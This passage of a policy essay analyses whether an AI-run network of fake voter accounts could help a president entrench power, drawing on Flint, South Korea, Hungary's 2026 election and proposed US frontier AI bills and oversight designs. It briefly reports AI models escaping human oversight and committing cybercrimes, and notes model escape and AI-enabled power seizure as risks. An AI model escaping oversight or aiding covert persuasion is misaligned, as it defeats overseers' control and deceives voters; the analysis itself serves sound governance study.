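The first premise is true of the president's campaign, but the situation isn't new. In Flint, some state appointees ran the city while others regulated its water. The evidence that the water was unsafe came from a federal employee, a university and a hospital, none of which answered to the governor. A federal campaign has no government above it, but it still faces judges, the states and the opposition in Congress. The premise is therefore true of the executive branch, which has most of the investigators, but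 not of the government as a whole.

The second premise isn't unique to covert persuasion either. Lead in water has no taste, and customers of companies that secretly fix prices may never learn they overpaid. Competition authorities deal with price-fixing partly by offering leniency to the first company that confesses, which gives each member of the cartel a reason to betray the others. The offer works because the authority is independent of the cartel. But an aide who wanted to confess to federal prosecutors would have to approach a department whose head the president appointed. A state prosecutor could offer a deal, though only on state charges.

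The harm from covert persuasion is also harder to measure. A blood test could identify the children in Flint who had absorbed lead, but no test can identify the voters the nurse persuaded. But covert persuasion has more motivated investigators than most hidden harms. A shopper who overpays by a few dollars has little reason to look for a cartel, while an opposition party could lose an election if it misses a network of fake voters. In Seoul, opposition politicians went to the agent's flat themselves.

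The first two conditions make each other worse. People usually rely on independent investigators to uncover hidden harm, and on the harm being too obvious to ignore when investigators are compromised. The president's campaign would weaken both safeguards.

### Older ways to damage an election

Governments have interfered with elections for as long as they have held them, so the third premise doesn't distinguish AI-run accounts from older methods. The table compares the two.

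| Method | Can voters see it? | Who has to cooperate? | What evidence remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot fraud | Usually not | Poll workers or officials, often in many places | Ballots, voter lists and counts that don't match |
| Gerrymandering | Yes | Usually a majority of legislators | The district map |
| Control of the media | Mostly | Owners, editors and reporters | Broadcasts and articles |
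| Fake accounts run by people | No | Thousands of people in South Korea | Payments, emails and witnesses |
| AI-run account network | No | Perhaps six aides | Usage logs, if anyone keeps them |

Gerrymandering is probably more powerful than covert persuasion, because it can turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. It is also visible, though that doesn't guarantee a remedy. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts can't decide whether a map is too partisan. But opponents can at least campaign against a map they can see. In 2018, Michigan's voters took redistricting away from their legislature and gave it to an independent commission.

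The AI-run network is new in that it combines concealment with a very small staff. This claim is narrower than the third premise and doesn't imply that AI would move more votes than the older methods.

### Hungary's election of April 2026

Hungary is a recent test of how far media control protects an incumbent. Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010 and won three more elections while in office. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, estimated that his party, Fidesz, effectively controlled about 80% of Hungary's media. Before the 2022 election, public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes to speak. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), far-right movements around the world saw Orbán as an example of how to use state power to undermine opponents.

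Orbán lost by a wide margin on April 12, 2026. With nearly all ballots counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 53.6% of the vote and Fidesz had 37.8%, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 138 seats to 55 in the 199-seat parliament. Tisza had never contested a national parliamentary election before, and preliminary figures put turnout at a record 79.5%, according to *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM.

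Fidesz's own electoral system made its defeat worse. In 2014 the system gave the party two thirds of the seats for about 45% of the vote. In 2026 it gave Tisza 69% of the seats for 53.6%, enough to change the constitution. A rule that helps an incumbent while it is the largest party can help the opposition just as much after a big swing.

Orbán lost despite his control of the media, but that control may still have helped him. Without it, he might have lost by more, or years earlier. The result also doesn't distinguish the effect of media control from the effects of the economy, corruption or a strong opponent. Many Hungarians knew which channels supported the government and could discount what they heard, but voters get no such warning when a fake account poses as a neighbour.

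Even so, Orbán had advantages far beyond 5,000 social media accounts, and they couldn't save a government that was nearly 16 points behind. Hungary is weaker evidence of what a covert campaign could do in a close race. The case also shows that elections are a check on a government only if the loser leaves office. Michigan Public reports that people had worried about whether Orbán would concede, but he congratulated Magyar surprisingly early on election night.

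### Can a small advantage entrench a government?

The fourth premise is that one stolen victory helps to produce the next. Suppose polls show a tied race and that the final margin usually differs from the polls by a few points (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4). A campaign that gets half a percent of voters to switch to the incumbent adds one point to the incumbent's margin and raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. If the incumbent trails by ten points in the polls, the same campaign raises that chance only from 0.6% to 1.2%.

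If a covert campaign raised the chance of winning a tied election from 50% to 60%, the chance of winning three in a row would rise from 12.5% (0.5^3) to about 22% (0.6^3). Entrenchment could raise it further, because a re-elected president can replace officials, appoint judges and support changes to the election rules. If each victory adds five percentage points to the chance of winning the next election, the chance of winning all three becomes 27% (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.7). But an honest winner has the same powers, and with the same bonus would win all three about 17% of the time (0.5 × 0.55 × 0.6). The covert campaign would therefore increase the chance of a long hold on power by about ten percentage points.

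That estimate is generous to the campaign because it assumes that every election is tied and that the accounts change half a percent of votes each time. At the effect size measured for US presidential candidates, changing that many votes would require real conversations with nearly a quarter of all voters. If persuasion is weaker than that, the fourth premise loses most of its support.

The opposition could also copy the method, so an advantage gained in one election might disappear by the next. Unlike a private campaign, a president could prevent this by having the Justice Department prosecute the opposition for running fake accounts while leaving the president's own fake accounts alone.

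South Korea is evidence against permanent entrenchment, because its courts convicted the former spy chief while the party that had benefited was still in power. But the courts punished officials without undoing the election. In Flint, too, residents could replace the mayor and the water supply but couldn't reverse the lead exposure. Some of the damage from a covert campaign may also be permanent, for example if the winner starts a war or appoints a judge for life.

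American voters can also still remove a party from power. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect Democrats to retake Congress in January 2027 and hold many more hearings. Many of the checks depend on who controls Congress, and that can change halfway through a president's term. This doesn't show that the country could withstand a covert campaign, since nobody has shown that one took place.

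Forethought makes a much stronger claim about entrenchment, that leaders who seized power with AI could keep it indefinitely. That claim depends on systems far more capable than today's, including some that run the armed forces. The evidence on fake voters alone supports the more modest claim that they might decide a close election, and that the usual corrections might begin only after the winners had taken office. This is a good reason to have safeguards that the executive doesn't control, even if gerrymandering takes more influence away from voters.

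### Who would oversee the government under the new bills?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate frontier AI, called FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The Commerce Secretary works for the president. Each bill would affect who might discover that the president's aides were using a Labor Department account to run fake voters, though none was written with a secret re-election campaign in mind.

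The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require AI developers to manage "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". That exclusion wouldn't apply to the aides' campaign, which is illegal, but the invented nurse's posts still wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk because they don't kill anyone or destroy property.

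An under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. They would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, which guards against the usual kind of regulatory capture. But the same under secretary could revoke their licences, so they might hesitate to report something that embarrassed the president.

FRONTIER includes one route around the executive, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under the bill. If Congress added covert government persuasion to the incidents that companies must report, a state attorney general could learn about the nurse without waiting for Commerce to act. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

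MONITOR goes further by requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues that Congress failed on social media by letting technology companies regulate themselves, and he calls for independent monitors inside AI companies. But approving a model doesn't by itself limit what an agency does with it afterwards.

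Licensing could also give the executive a new way to pressure companies. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its contract terms. A company waiting for approval of its next model would have even more to lose by refusing an official's request. The official wouldn't need to threaten anything, because a delay of a few months could be expensive enough to make the company comply.

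Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would also set safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said when introducing the outline that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The same principle applies to the executive, but under this bill a government evaluator who discovered the aides' campaign would report it to the president's own administration.

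SAFE AI's other tools are also poorly suited to the campaign. The evaluators test models before release, but the aides misuse one already in service. The liability rule concerns unintended actions, but the nurse does exactly what the aides want. Most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028, four months before the next presidential election.

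The House draft that preceded FRONTIER came closer to limiting the government itself. It covered "jawboning", in which officials informally pressure companies, and a review of how federal agencies adopt AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. But it would also have temporarily overridden state laws on the development of AI models, while the three newer proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

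### The danger of leaving companies unchecked

The risk that a president might abuse an AI regulator is a poor reason to have no regulator. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition cited recent cases of AI models escaping human oversight and committing cybercrimes, and argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. One signatory, Public Citizen, filed complaints against the administration over its shutdown messages, so a group can distrust the current executive and still want the government to regulate AI.

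Leaving companies alone wouldn't keep the president out of AI either. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Officials can also use contracts and security designations to influence companies. A statute could limit these powers, but without one the executive largely decides how to use them. A company without effective oversight could also run a covert campaign itself or help the president run one.

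By contrast, a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government use emergency powers to block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The advocates' concern is serious, because a model that is attacking computer systems could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. But requiring a court's approval could also protect a company from officials who wanted to punish it for refusing illegal work.

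Congress could reduce this conflict by letting an emergency order take effect at once and expire after a few days unless a judge upheld it. The regulator could then stop a dangerous model quickly, but couldn't keep a disobedient company closed until after an election without giving a court its reasons.

### Dividing control

Several bodies could share the work of overseeing AI, and each would protect against a different failure.

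| Who holds the power | How it could limit the executive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | It could inspect companies and stop models quickly | It answers to the president |
| Congress and its auditors | They could examine how agencies use AI | They need access to records and can't enforce the law themselves |
| Courts | They could review emergency orders and hold sealed logs | They act only when somebody brings a case |
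| States | They could require companies to report to state officials | They have little power over federal agencies |
| Outside evaluators | They could publish what they find | They depend on somebody for access, money or a licence |

Forethought recommends that both the legislature and the executive build technical expertise, and that a rule prohibit government AI from serving partisan interests. Congress could give its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the staff and the legal right to inspect agencies' AI accounts. But it couldn't make the GAO a second regulator, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give the power to carry out laws to an official it can remove, in that case the head of the GAO.

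States already have some of the necessary laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws mainly concern companies, but a state that receives incident reports directly doesn't have to rely on Washington for information. Different rules in each state cost companies money, which is the usual argument for a single national standard. If Congress adopts one for safety testing, it could still let states receive reports and investigate.

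The federal government can weaken this check too. The Regulatory Review reports that in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws, including those that require bots to identify themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator. Voters could reward Fiefia for resisting the White House because the dispute was public, whereas they would not know about an official's private request to an AI company.

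Dividing power among several bodies can also lead them to give contradictory orders or each wait for another to act. Suppose three independent bodies each have a 50% chance of recognising a real covert campaign and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists.

| Who has to agree | Chance of catching a real campaign | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 87.5% | 14% |
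| At least two | 50% | 0.7% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% |

The number of bodies that must agree should depend on the action. Any one of them should be able to send its evidence to both parties in Congress, because secrecy helps the aides and because others can check a mistaken report. Shutting down a model or removing thousands of accounts before an election should require at least two bodies to agree, since a false alarm could silence real voters.

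Forethought acknowledges that a determined president might try to dismantle such a system. Some parts would be harder to remove than others, because the president can dismiss an under secretary in a day but can't repeal a state law or dismiss a judge. Forethought also argues that people have good reason to agree on limits in advance when they don't know who will hold power. Neither party knows who will control the executive after 2028, so both could benefit from limits on it now, though the party in office would have to accept them first.
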